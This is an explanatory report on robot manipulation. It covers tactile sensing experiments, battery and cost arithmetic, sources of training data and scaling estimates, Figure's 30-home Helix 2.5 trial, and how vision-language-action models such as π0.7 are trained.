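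The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had learned to light matches with her sense of touch and then suddenly lost that sense, while a robot could learn to rely on cameras from the start. A reader of the essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag they can't see into and pull out the right object.

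### What plain grippers and tactile hands have achieved

Holson has admitted he was wrong to think that turning a key and handling peanut butter required force sensing or many-fingered hands. Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours of training data for most of his tasks. But the success rate across the tasks averaged only 52%, so cameras were enough to make the tasks possible but not yet reliable.

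Yang and colleagues ran the most useful test of touch, because they changed only the sensors. Using a robot arm with a plain two-fingered gripper, they trained separate policies on the same demonstrations, with and without a wrist camera and touch pads. Every policy also had more distant cameras. The table gives success rates over 60 trials each.

| Task | Neither | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Both |
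|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch made the biggest difference in the bag task, which is close to Brooks's own example. The advantage of touch over a wrist camera was statistically significant for the bag and the whiteboard but not for the plug. Adding touch to a policy that already had a wrist camera didn't change its 60% success rate at placing a rigid block. Touch therefore seems to matter most when the contact is hidden or the robot has to maintain it. The study used one type of robot, one learning method and one training run per policy, so its results can't show why using both sensors was sometimes slightly worse than using touch alone.

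These results support Brooks on the value of touch but not on how hard it is to learn from. Each pad had 512 sensing points, and about 200 successful demonstrations per task were enough. The researchers turned the pressure readings into small greyscale images and fed them into a network first trained on photographs, so they didn't need a special theory of touch.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues did something similar with five-fingered hands in *DexTacWAM* (2026). Their system is a world-action model, a policy that also predicts what will happen next, in this case both the camera image and the pressure on each fingertip. They adapted it to touch with about four hours of recordings, then trained it on roughly 100 demonstrations of each task. Over six tasks, including using tongs and unscrewing a bottle cap, it averaged 70.6 points out of 100, while π0.5, without touch, averaged 27.5.

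Touch sensors alone don't explain that gap. ViTacFormer, another system with touch, scored only 18.2, lower than π0.5 without touch. When Yuan and colleagues kept the touch readings but stopped their model from predicting future contact, its average score on four tasks fell from 74.7 to 26.6. These results give some support to Brooks's point about learning the right thing.

Other teams have found similar benefits from touch. In *Dex-X* (2026), which combines human videos with simulated contact, a robot picked up a cube in 28 of 30 trials with vision and touch, 14 without vision and 11 without touch. A simulator can therefore supply some of the touch data that videos lack. *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 80% success on five tasks after only 30 demonstrations using several kinds of touch sensor, while policies with vision alone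 failed.

So far, smaller touch datasets have been competitive. *SimpleTouch* (2026) reports 71.3% success on four real tasks without large-scale training on touch, compared with 62.5% for a competing method that had such training. Robots may still turn out to need a huge library of recorded touch, as language models needed the web.

The results suggest that Brooks is right that touch helps a great deal and probably wrong that learning from it must wait for decades of groundwork. But each system practised the tasks it was tested on, usually only a handful. None has shown the broad dexterity Brooks says is missing, and the tests don't bear on his point about fingers surviving years of work.

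Experts also disagree about whether hands or software are holding robots back today. Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that people who blame the hardware are "making excuses", because a person controlling it remotely can do so much with it. RoboDojo's real-robot results support him, since human operators did far better than any policy with the same arms. *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Wang Xingxing, the head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, also considers AI models the main bottleneck. Tedrake and Wang are probably right about tasks that suit a gripper. But as software improves, more of the remaining failures will involve tasks like peeling an orange, where the hand is the limit.

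### Batteries

A robot's battery has to power the motors and the onboard computer, and the robot has to carry it. Lithium-ion packs store very roughly 200 watt-hours per kilogram. A humanoid that uses 500 watts on average needs 2 kilowatt-hours for four hours of work, so its pack would weigh about 10 kg.

Working for 16 hours on one charge would take 40 kg of batteries, more than half the weight of many full-size humanoids. The true figure would be higher, because a heavier robot needs stronger motors and uses more energy with each step. A wheeled robot can carry a larger pack more easily, and the extra weight low in its base makes it more stable.

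Recharging often makes more sense for most robots. At 2 kilowatts, the 2 kilowatt-hour pack takes at least an hour to fill. A robot that works for four hours and charges for one is available 80% of the time, so it needs 20 hours to do 16 hours of work. That may suit a home, where the robot can charge overnight or between chores. A factory with continuous shifts would need spare robots or batteries that can be swapped in minutes. Agility's latest robots charge faster and run longer between charges than its earlier ones, according to *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026).

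### Prices and parts

Small Chinese humanoids are now cheap enough for hobbyists. Unitree launched its R1 in 2025 starting at $5,900 and its larger G1 in 2024 starting at $16,000. 1X began selling its household humanoid NEO for $20,000 in 2025, and Elon Musk has predicted that Tesla's Optimus could cost as little, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Full-size machines for research and industry have cost much more. Unitree's H1 sold for about $90,000, and Black describes the relatively high cost of Agility's robots as an obstacle to wider use.

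A low price doesn't mean a robot can do useful work. Life.ru cites an estimate from The Economist that about 60% of humanoids go into data collection, research and entertainment. Base prices can also leave out dexterous hands, which a robot may need for housework.

A robot's cost depends heavily on how many actuators it has, since each one needs a motor, magnets, bearings, gears, an encoder and electronics. At $300 each, 30 actuators would cost $9,000, not counting the hands, battery or computer. Precision gears and roller screws are expensive because machining them is slow and takes skill, but their price should fall as manufacturers make more of them.

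Durability affects a robot's hourly cost as much as the purchase price does. A joint that bends every three seconds reaches 20 million bends after about 16,700 hours. A $20,000 robot that lasted that long would cost $1.20 an hour, before repairs, electricity and human help. If it wore out after 2 million bends, it would cost $12 an hour. A $90,000 robot that lasted the full 20 million would cost $5.40 an hour, less than half as much.

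China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total, according to a Chinese industry body that Jungco cites. *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Unitree alone shipped more than 5,500 in 2025.

The dependence extends to parts. Compact, powerful motors need rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. When it restricted exports of some rare earths and magnets in April 2025, Musk said the controls had affected Optimus. China also has many makers of motors, gears and screws close to the robot factories, so engineers there can often get a new part made quickly and cheaply.

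In June 2026, three US lawmakers introduced a bill to ban Chinese robots that the government considers a threat to national security, and one sponsor singled out Unitree, Campbell reports. The ban could protect American robot makers from cheaper competitors, but they would still need magnets and other parts. Companies can build these supply chains outside China, though new magnet plants and precision gear factories take years to set up, and the robots would probably cost more in the meantime.

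## Collecting the data a robot learns from

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons. The text supplies both the input and the correct output, because the model only has to predict the next word. A robot's policy has to predict movements from what the robot senses, so it needs recordings that pair the two. Everyday life produces almost no such recordings, so robot developers have to make most of their own.

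### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset at the time held about one year of recordings and took almost a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset of the same size as the model's would take about 100,000 years.

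Goldberg doesn't expect the wait to be that long. He accepts that large datasets will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and uses the figure to argue about how long that will take. He proposes putting robots to work now on narrow jobs, making them reliable with conventional engineering, and recording what they do. He has a commercial interest in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which uses it to build package-sorting robots.

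The estimate assumes that collection stays slow. The roboticist Chris Paxton replies in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* that companies can speed it up with larger fleets, simulation and video of people. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years. Collection has sped up a great deal since 2025. By July 2026, Xiaomi had over 100,000 hours of recordings, or more than 11 years. By September, people were uploading almost six years of video a day to Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. At that pace, Index would reach 100,000 years in about 48 years, although video of people is not robot data.

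Goldberg's comparison also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model. Children learn to handle objects within a few years, so the skill doesn't require 100,000 years of experience, though no robot yet learns as efficiently as a child. Most vision-language-action models start with knowledge from the web, so they need robot data mainly to learn movement. Hours are also a crude measure of data, because a robot learns far less from 1,000 hours of folding the same towel than from 1,000 hours of different chores.

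Roboticists disagree about whether data will be enough. Goldberg moderated a May 2025 debate in Atlanta on the question, published as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus argued that the equations engineers use to describe a controlled setting stop working outside it. Russ Tedrake, on the same side, described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As its training data grew, it began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers had previously programmed by hand.

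Leslie Kaelbling replied that a system without an underlying mathematical model can work well until it suddenly fails, which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Aude Billard added that real-world data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly. Tedrake himself expects robots to need both data and models. Experiments in 2026 support Tedrake and Rus on the narrower point that more data helps, but they also show that it removes the remaining failures slowly.

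### Five sources of data

The main sources differ in whether they capture a robot's own movements and whether the contact with objects is real.

| Source | What developers record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's camera images, joint angles and commands | Variety, since each new place needs a robot and an operator |
| Handheld grippers | Images from the gripper, its path and how far it opens | The robot's arm and base, and usually grip force |
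| Video of people | The scene and the person's visible movements | Exact 3D motion, forces and robot commands |
| Simulation | Every position, command and force | Accurate friction, bending and slipping |
| Robots' own experience | Sensor readings, commands and results, including failures | Tasks the robot can't yet attempt |

### Teleoperation

ALOHA, a low-cost teleoperation system, has two pairs of arms. The operator moves one pair by hand and the other pair copies the motion, while a computer saves the joint angles and camera images. The policy then learns to predict the operator's movements from the images, which is called imitation learning. The policy is simple to transfer because the recordings come from the same kind of robot that will do the work. Using the recordings for a robot with different arms or cameras takes some conversion or extra training.

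Paxton's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* puts the price of a mobile ALOHA kit with four arms at a bit over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. Over 10,000 hours of recording, that is about $3 an hour, so the operator's pay is probably the larger expense. The operator also has to reset the scene and repeat the task many times. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes the resulting data as highly redundant, with too few tasks and places.

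Even so, fairly small amounts of data help. *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* found that pre-training policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks made them more successful and more robust than training them on a single task. It compared the policies in blind, randomised trials, with 1,800 on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation.

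### Handheld grippers

Developers can collect more varied data when they don't have to bring a robot. With the Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI, a person does a chore while holding a robot-style gripper with a camera attached. Software calculates the gripper's path through the room and how far its jaws open at each moment. The robot later carries a similar gripper and camera, so its images are much like those the person recorded.

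The recordings show where the gripper went but not how an arm should get it there. Xiaomi's model therefore predicts each position of the gripper relative to its current one, and the robot works out the joint angles. A person may still have reached into a cupboard from an angle the robot's arm can't reach.

There is no robot to buy, move or repair, so most of the cost is wages. At an illustrative $15 an hour, 100,000 hours would cost $1.5 million in wages. Xiaomi's collectors worked in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites, as well as outdoors.

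Labelling that much data by hand would have been impractical, so Xiaomi cut the recordings into clips of equal length and had an AI model describe how the gripper and objects changed in each. Processing the whole dataset took about two weeks. The policy learned from these descriptions to produce movements that take the scene from one state to another.

Xiaomi then post-trained the policy on about 10,000 hours of other recordings, including over 7,200 hours from its own robots. This taught the policy to control a robot's body and to follow commands such as "put the shoes away" instead of descriptions of change. So Xiaomi needed less teleoperation because of the handheld grippers, but it still needed some.

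### Video of people

Video is the most plentiful source of data but the hardest to convert into robot movements. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it showing people cooking, folding and stacking. Exact motions are difficult to recover from video, and it doesn't show how hard a person grips. Rus's laboratory collects some of this missing information by fitting volunteers with sensors that also record fingertip pressure, gaze and muscle movement while they cook.

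Figure pays people to film themselves working. It launched its app quietly in May 2026 and renamed it Index in August, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 264,000 downloads, 16 million uploaded videos and $15 million in payments. The app was then processing 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. Four months at that rate would come to about 5 million hours. Uploads were presumably slower in the early months, so the payments come to at least about $3 per uploaded hour.

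Each 1,000 hours of Index contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. Before training, Figure filters out poor footage, checks for fraud, removes near-duplicates and rebalances the mix of tasks, so it trains on less footage than people upload. It also adds written descriptions. Figure says it first tried to buy data, but the sellers couldn't meet its needs for quantity, variety and quality.

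Robots can learn some skills from video alone. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned to walk through cluttered homes to places such as the kitchen table from video that people had recorded from their own viewpoint, without any robot demonstrations. Walking to a table requires only a suitable path, but picking up a plate also requires the right finger positions and forces. Figure still adds task-specific training for chores that use the hands.

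### Simulation

A simulator records everything and can run much faster than real time. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how Figure used one to teach a robot to walk. Engineers built a virtual copy of the robot and had it try to walk millions of times. A program scored each attempt, and training adjusted the policy until the virtual robot could walk. The policy also worked when Figure installed it on a physical robot. The company said the virtual robot got years of practice in a few hours.

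Training in simulation can also build on recordings of people. Figure trained Helix 02's whole-body controller on over 1,000 hours of human movement and in simulation. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

Skills for handling objects transfer less well from simulation because small errors matter more. Goldberg notes that a difference of less than a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Friction depends on tiny variations in a surface, and soft objects bend in ways that are hard to measure, let alone simulate. A policy can therefore learn a grip that works only in the simulator. Simulated contact still improved real grasping in the Dex-X experiments on touch. Once developers have built the scenes, extra practice requires only computing time, so even a partly accurate simulator can be worthwhile.

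### Robots' own experience

A working robot records real objects, its own movements and what went wrong. Developers don't have to convert this data, and the robot's paid work can cover part of the cost of collecting it. Goldberg reports that Ambi's robots collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. That is far more than the largest demonstration dataset he knew of, but it covers a narrow kind of work.

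Getting started is difficult because general-purpose robots can't collect data before they exist. Someone also has to work out which attempts succeeded, and a robot that rarely succeeds records mostly failures. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving robots a narrower job lets a company deploy them sooner. Those robots also collect less varied data, so developers still need other sources.

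### How much data 99% would take

Xiaomi tested how much its handheld-gripper recordings help. It pre-trained four copies of the same model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of a subset of its data totalling about 20,000 hours. It pre-trained a fifth copy only on images and text, with no movement data. All five then had the same post-training and attempted four familiar chores in unseen rooms: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa.

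The success rate was 26% without movement data, 53% with an eighth of it and 75% with all of it. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added 6 percentage points. The largest gain was in storing shoes, where the success rate rose from 0% without movement data to 75% with all of it.

The last doubling cut failures from 31% to 25%. If every further doubling cuts them by the same proportion, the number of doublings *n* needed to reach 1% is:

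25% × (25/31)ⁿ = 1%, so *n* = ln 25 / ln(31/25) ≈ 15

That would take 20,000 × 2¹⁵ ≈ 655 million hours of recordings, or about 75,000 years. This is close to Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years, which he reached by a completely different method. At $15 an hour, the wages would come to nearly $10 billion.

Lower targets need much less data. On the same trend, 90% would take about 380,000 hours, less than four times what Xiaomi already has, and 95% would take about 3.6 million. Most of the data is needed for the last few percentage points, which determine whether an owner can leave the robot unsupervised.

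A single doubling is weak evidence for such a long extrapolation. With 100 trials per model, the standard error on a 6-point difference would also be about 6 points. If the true gain was 9 points, from 69% to 78%, nine more doublings would be enough, or about 10 million hours. If it was 3 points, the robot would need 33 more doublings, or about 170 trillion hours, which is more than anyone could collect.

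The earlier results make the central estimate somewhat more believable. Going from an eighth to a half of the data cut failures from 47% to 31%, which is also about 19% per doubling. But the results cover only an eightfold range of data, and the extrapolation extends that range more than 30,000-fold. Failures could fall more slowly if the remaining ones come from situations that appear only once in many thousands of hours, or from limits of the gripper.

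It could also get better:

- Developers can aim for the robot's weaknesses. An hour of recordings of slippery dishes may help more than another hour of what it already does well.
- Robots can get better at noticing and retrying failed grasps.
- Larger models learn more from the same recordings. Xiaomi's success rate rose from 75% to 79% when it doubled the size of its model.
- Some training on the job itself may make up for a lack of general data. After 144 hours of examples across four new chores, Xiaomi's robot packed boxes successfully in all ten of its trials.

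The 655 million hours are therefore best read as the amount of data needed to reach 99% by collecting more of the same kind and changing nothing else. Developers are unlikely to take that approach, but they can't count on current collection rates alone to produce a reliable household robot.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unseen homes

Figure's 30-home trial tested whether video of people could prepare a humanoid for homes it had never entered. The company pre-trained Helix 2.5 on Index alone, then trained it further on each of three chores with data from outside the 30 homes. This produced three separate policies, which the company kept the same in every home.

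According to 爱范儿, the comparison policies differed only in lacking Index pre-training, and the evaluation was blind. The table shows whole-task successes from Figure's chart, as reproduced in 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026).

| Chore | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
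| Putting away 13 to 15 toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Total | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the total without Index as 9%, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%. Either way, the difference from the total with Index is far too large to be due to chance.

The conditions were fairly demanding. Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding beforehand, and an AI model and then a person checked that none appeared in the task data. The robot used the sofas and beds already in each home. Staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels without a fixed layout. The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in one video the robot took over five minutes to fold four towels.

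Tidying toys had the lowest success rate partly because it has the most steps. If each toy or towel is an independent attempt, a 40% success rate for 14 toys means about 94% per toy, and 62% for four towels means about 89% per towel. The robot was therefore probably better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel.

Index contained some examples of these chores. None made up more than 1.90% of the data, but 1.9% of a million hours would still be 19,000 hours. The result therefore shows transfer from people to a robot and from homes in the data to new ones, but not to new chores.

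The trial's most important technical limit is that the comparison policies started from random weights, so they had to learn to see as well as to move from the task data alone. Most developers would start from a vision-language model. Xiaomi's model without movement data started that way and reached 26%, though on different chores and with a different robot. So the trial shows that pre-training on Index is much better than no pre-training, but not how much it adds to the usual starting point.

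Figure also ran the trial, chose the chores and rented the homes. It published about four hours of video, which lets outsiders check some of the work, but an independent team might have picked messier homes or harder chores. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) says the 30 homes still looked rather like well-lit show flats.

Two competitors criticised the result itself. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization, and pointed to the 183 failures. His company reports folding 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Each of its trials covered one garment, so the fairer comparison is with Figure's estimated 89% per towel, though the items and places still differed.

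Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, went further and said the failures prove that imitation learning doesn't generalize, since a system that generalizes should work every time. That seems wrong, because it assumes that every failure happened because the home was new. According to 腾讯科技, Helix 2.5 used half the task data and roughly matched the success rate of a Helix 02 policy that had trained in the place where Figure tested it. This suggests that many of the failures happened because the chores were difficult, and would have happened in a familiar home too.

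Figure also reports what it calls the first scaling law for transfer from humans to a humanoid. It pre-trained four models of the same size, doubling the amount of Index data from each model to the next, and gave them all the same further training. It then measured how well each one predicted the next movements in robot recordings it hadn't trained on. The error fell smoothly with each doubling. From the results of the three models pre-trained on less data, Figure predicted the fourth model's error to within 0.54% of the total drop in error across all four.

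A company can use this curve to estimate how far additional data will reduce the prediction error before paying for it. But the curve doesn't give success rates. A small error in predicting a movement may not matter in open space, but may make the robot drop a glass at the edge of a shelf. Xiaomi tested its models at both stages and found that more data improved movement prediction and success on real chores. Figure has published real-world success rates only with and without Index, so nobody can yet tell from its results how many more hours of video would raise the success rate from 56% to 90%.

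## Training the model that turns sight and instructions into movement

Developers turn recordings into a policy by training a neural network to reproduce the movements in them. Most start with a vision-language model, which already has knowledge from the web.

### From camera image to joint command

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's model of the same name in unusual detail. The model has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Roughly 4 billion are in Google's Gemma 3, a vision-language model, and 860 million are in the "action expert", a smaller network that produces the movements.

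The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, and a few earlier frames. It divides each image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also converts the words of the instruction and the joint angles into tokens. The layers of the vision-language model combine information across the tokens, which links the word "plate" to the patches that show the plate.

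The action expert uses the result to produce an action chunk of 50 commands. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot uses only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk based on more recent images.

A command is usually a target angle for each joint. A simple controller compares the target with the measured angle and sets the motor's torque, much like a spring and shock absorber pulling the joint toward the target. If the command is instead a target position for the gripper, software first calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there.

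### The imitation objective

π0.5, π0.7 and Xiaomi's model all learn mainly by imitation. Training looks for the parameters θ that make this average as large as possible:

E[ log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) ], over examples (o, ℓ, a) from D

- D is the dataset of demonstrations, and E means the average over examples from it.
- o is what the robot's sensors recorded at one moment: the images and the joint readings.
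- ℓ is the instruction.
- a is the chunk of movements that the demonstrator made next.
- π_θ(a | o, ℓ) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives to that chunk in that situation.

Training adjusts the model to make the demonstrators' movements as probable as possible. The logarithm makes the penalty very large when the model treats something a demonstrator did as nearly impossible. The objective doesn't measure whether the task succeeded, so the model copies clumsy demonstrations as faithfully as good ones.

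### One chunk, from random noise to movement

Demonstrators do the same task in different ways. Suppose half move the gripper past a glass on the left and half on the right. A model trained to predict the single movement with the smallest squared error will output the average of the two, which sends the gripper into the glass.

Flow matching avoids this by starting from random numbers and moving them step by step towards one plausible movement. Yu and colleagues write the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, like this:

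loss = E[ ‖ v_θ(A^τ, τ, o, ℓ) − (A − ε) ‖² ], where A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

- A is the demonstrated chunk, written as a list of numbers.
- ε is a list of the same length filled with random noise from a bell curve.
- τ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the blend A^τ is pure noise, and at 1 it is the demonstration.
- A − ε is the direction from the noise to the demonstration.
- v_θ is the model's prediction of that direction. It depends on the blend, τ, the sensor readings and the instruction.
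- ‖…‖² squares the errors and adds them up, and E averages over demonstrations, noise and values of τ.

During training, the model receives the blend but never A itself, so it has to use the images and the instruction to work out what the noisy numbers should become.

When the robot runs, there is no demonstration, so the software starts with random noise. The model predicts a direction, the software shifts the noise a small step that way, and the two repeat. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* uses five steps, each adding a fifth of the predicted direction.

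The glass shows how this works with a single number, where −1 means passing on the left and +1 on the right. If the noise happens to be 0.5, a perfectly trained model with five steps produces:

0.50 → 0.40 → 0.33 → 0.34 → 0.60 → 1.00

At first the number is nearly all noise and gives little indication of which side to choose, so the model predicts a direction towards the middle. As τ rises, a positive number becomes much more likely to have come from a right-hand demonstration, and the last two steps take it to +1. Starting from −0.5 would give −1, so the gripper passes on one side of the glass or the other, never through it.

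A real chunk is much longer. Two six-jointed arms, each with a gripper, need 14 numbers per command, so a chunk of 50 commands contains 700 numbers. The action network adjusts all 700 together in repeated steps, so the end of the chunk fits the beginning. Because these steps use only this smaller network, the large vision-language model has to run only once per chunk. Software then converts the finished numbers into angles or distances and sends them to the controllers.

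Some models instead turn movements into tokens and predict them one at a time, as a chatbot predicts words. Black and colleagues used both methods for π0.5. With tokens, the first phase of training was simpler and needed less computation, and flow matching in the second phase gave finer movements and faster control.

### Predicting movements or predicting the scene

World-action models, which predict the scene as well as the movement, usually start from a video model instead of a vision-language model. Supporters of this approach argue that video shows how cloth folds and objects tip over, which text and still pictures mostly don't. Those who favor vision-language-action models (VLAs) argue that vision-language models are better at interpreting instructions.

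Direct comparisons don't yet favour either design. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that in simulated tests, π0.5, a VLA, succeeded in 18 of 50 trials and DreamZero, a world-action model, in 17. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Xiaomi's VLA scored 34.0 points out of 100 and OpenWAM, a world-action model, scored 32.7. But these models also differ in their training data, so the results don't isolate the effect of the design.

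Tests that change only the prediction are more informative. In the best of them, DexTacWAM, the system for hands with touch sensors, did far worse when its developers stopped it from predicting future contact.

π0.7 combines the two approaches. A separate 14-billion-parameter image model draws what the cameras should show a few seconds later, and the VLA uses the picture as a goal. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, but a picture of the gripper on the handle does. The robot gets a new picture every four seconds, or sooner if the next step changes, so it avoids the expense of generating continuous video.

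### One model for many robots

If a company trained a separate model for each robot, every new robot would need its own large dataset. Sharing one model among robots is difficult because they differ in their number of joints, the length of their arms and the meaning of their commands.

Xiaomi uses relative gripper positions, so "move forward" produces the same numbers on any arm. Training ignores the entries for parts that a robot doesn't have, such as a waist.

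*RynnVLA-Latent* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses no robot commands in the first phase of training. One network compares two nearby video frames, compresses the change between them into a short code, and stores the camera's own movement separately. A policy then learns to predict these codes from images and instructions. This allowed the team to pool 30,100 hours of video of people, robots and simulations, much of which had no record of commands. The policy needs recordings with commands only at the end, when it learns to control a particular robot. It had the highest success rates of the methods the team compared on six real tasks.

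The most impressive evidence that different robots can share training data comes from π0.7, a model from Physical Intelligence. The company had collected most of its laundry data on small, light arms. It then tested the model on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier, and for which it had no laundry data. π0.7 folded shirts in 80% of trials.

Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators tried the same task and succeeded in 80.6% of trials. They averaged 375 hours of practice at controlling robots, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. On the small arms, operators often tilted the gripper to pinch the cloth against the table. On the large arms, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited those arms better.

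π0.7 had trained on plenty of shirt folding, so only the combination of task and robot was new. The operators were also on their first attempts and would presumably have improved. Even so, the result suggests that a company can collect data on cheap arms and use it on expensive ones.

### Written steps or direct output

Like π0.5, π0.7 can write down the next step before producing movements. This lets it use what it learned from text to break a long chore into steps. A person can also write the steps for it.

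Ai and colleagues used this to teach π0.7 new chores by talking to it. Asking the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer didn't work, and none of the company's robot data showed that task. But when a person gave one instruction at a time ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"), π0.7 could follow them. The team then trained the part of the system that writes the steps on these spoken instructions. Across five unfamiliar tasks, the robot did about as well alone as it had with a person instructing it, and nobody had to teleoperate it.

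The method works only if the robot can already carry out each step. π0.7's training data included similar appliances, both in videos of people and in other laboratories' datasets.

Other models go straight from images and an instruction to movements. This is faster and avoids the risk of a wrong written step sending the arm to the wrong object. It's a sensible choice for short tasks such as plugging in a charger. A long chore in an unfamiliar kitchen benefits more from written steps, because the robot has to keep track of what comes next.

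### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Because reinforcement learning trains the policy to succeed instead of to copy, it can make a robot better or faster than its demonstrators, which imitation can't easily do. The robot attempts the task, receives a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat the movements that helped.

It is hard to work out which movements helped the robot succeed. Making an espresso takes thousands of commands, and the robot may get a single reward at the end. For π*0.6, from November 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a second network to estimate from the current images how far the robot is from finishing. A movement counts as good if it brings the estimated finish closer than expected. The policy trains on both good and bad movements, labeled as such, and is given the "good" label when the robot is working. The training data also includes corrections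 by people who took over during a mistake. The company reported that this method more than doubled the number of successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures.

But each π*0.6 policy was a specialist in one task. Ai and colleagues wanted a single model with the same skill, so they added the specialists' recorded attempts to π0.7's training data. They also included failures and poor demonstrations, which developers normally throw away.

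To stop the model from copying the bad examples, the team labelled each training example in its prompt. A prompt can include the task, the next step, a goal picture, the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. During training, the software randomly leaves out parts of the prompt so that the model can work without them. When the robot is in use, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fastest in the data.

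π0.7 roughly matched the success rates of the specialists at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It completed more boxes per hour, and more of the difficult laundry items. Versions trained without the labels, or without the robots' own attempts, did worse on every task, especially in speed.

In a separate experiment, the team sorted its laundry demonstrations by quality and speed and trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, with and without labels. As poorer demonstrations were added, the robot kept improving if the data was labeled but could get worse if it wasn't. This matters for the cost of data because working robots produce many mediocre attempts.

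These results support using both methods. Imitation gives the robot a policy that succeeds often enough to practise, and reinforcement learning makes it faster and more reliable. But π0.7 depended on someone first training specialists, and it had practised all the tasks in that comparison. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning on a few chores makes a robot reliable at chores it hasn't practised.

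### What a bigger model buys

Xiaomi also ran its four-chore test on models of about 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters, all trained on the same 20,000 hours of recordings. The models succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of trials, respectively. The success rate for putting shoes away improved most, from 58% to 75% to 92%, while the two larger models were about equally good at tidying a sofa.

With about 100 trials per model, the first increase is probably real, but chance could easily explain the second. Extra data also reduced errors in predicting movements more than extra parameters did. More varied data therefore looks like a better investment than more parameters for a company whose model has several billion.

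In November 2026, Yu and colleagues went much further with ScaleVLA. They trained the same kind of action network on top of existing vision-language models of 2 to 552 billion parameters, without changing the models themselves. The table shows results for three sizes of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 and for the largest model, which uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The first two columns of results are success rates on a set of LIBERO tasks after training on 5 or 50 demonstrations of each task. The third is for the altered tasks of LIBERO-PRO.

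| Parameters | 5 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | LIBERO-PRO | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 39.4% | 85.6% | 23.3% | 115 ms |
| 8 billion | 60.6% | 88.6% | 31.3% | 125 ms |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 95.2% | 30.1% | 141 ms |
| 552 billion | 77.4% | 95.4% | 45.1% | 216 ms |

The largest model helped most when demonstrations were scarce or the scene had changed. With plenty of demonstrations of a familiar task, the 32-billion-parameter model performed just as well.

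It's less clear that size caused the improvement. On LIBERO-PRO, the 32-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one, and in a second family, Qwen3-VL, the 32-billion version did worse than the 2-billion one. The 552-billion model comes from a different developer and received more than twice as many tokens per observation. Better pre-training or more visual detail could explain some of the improvement.

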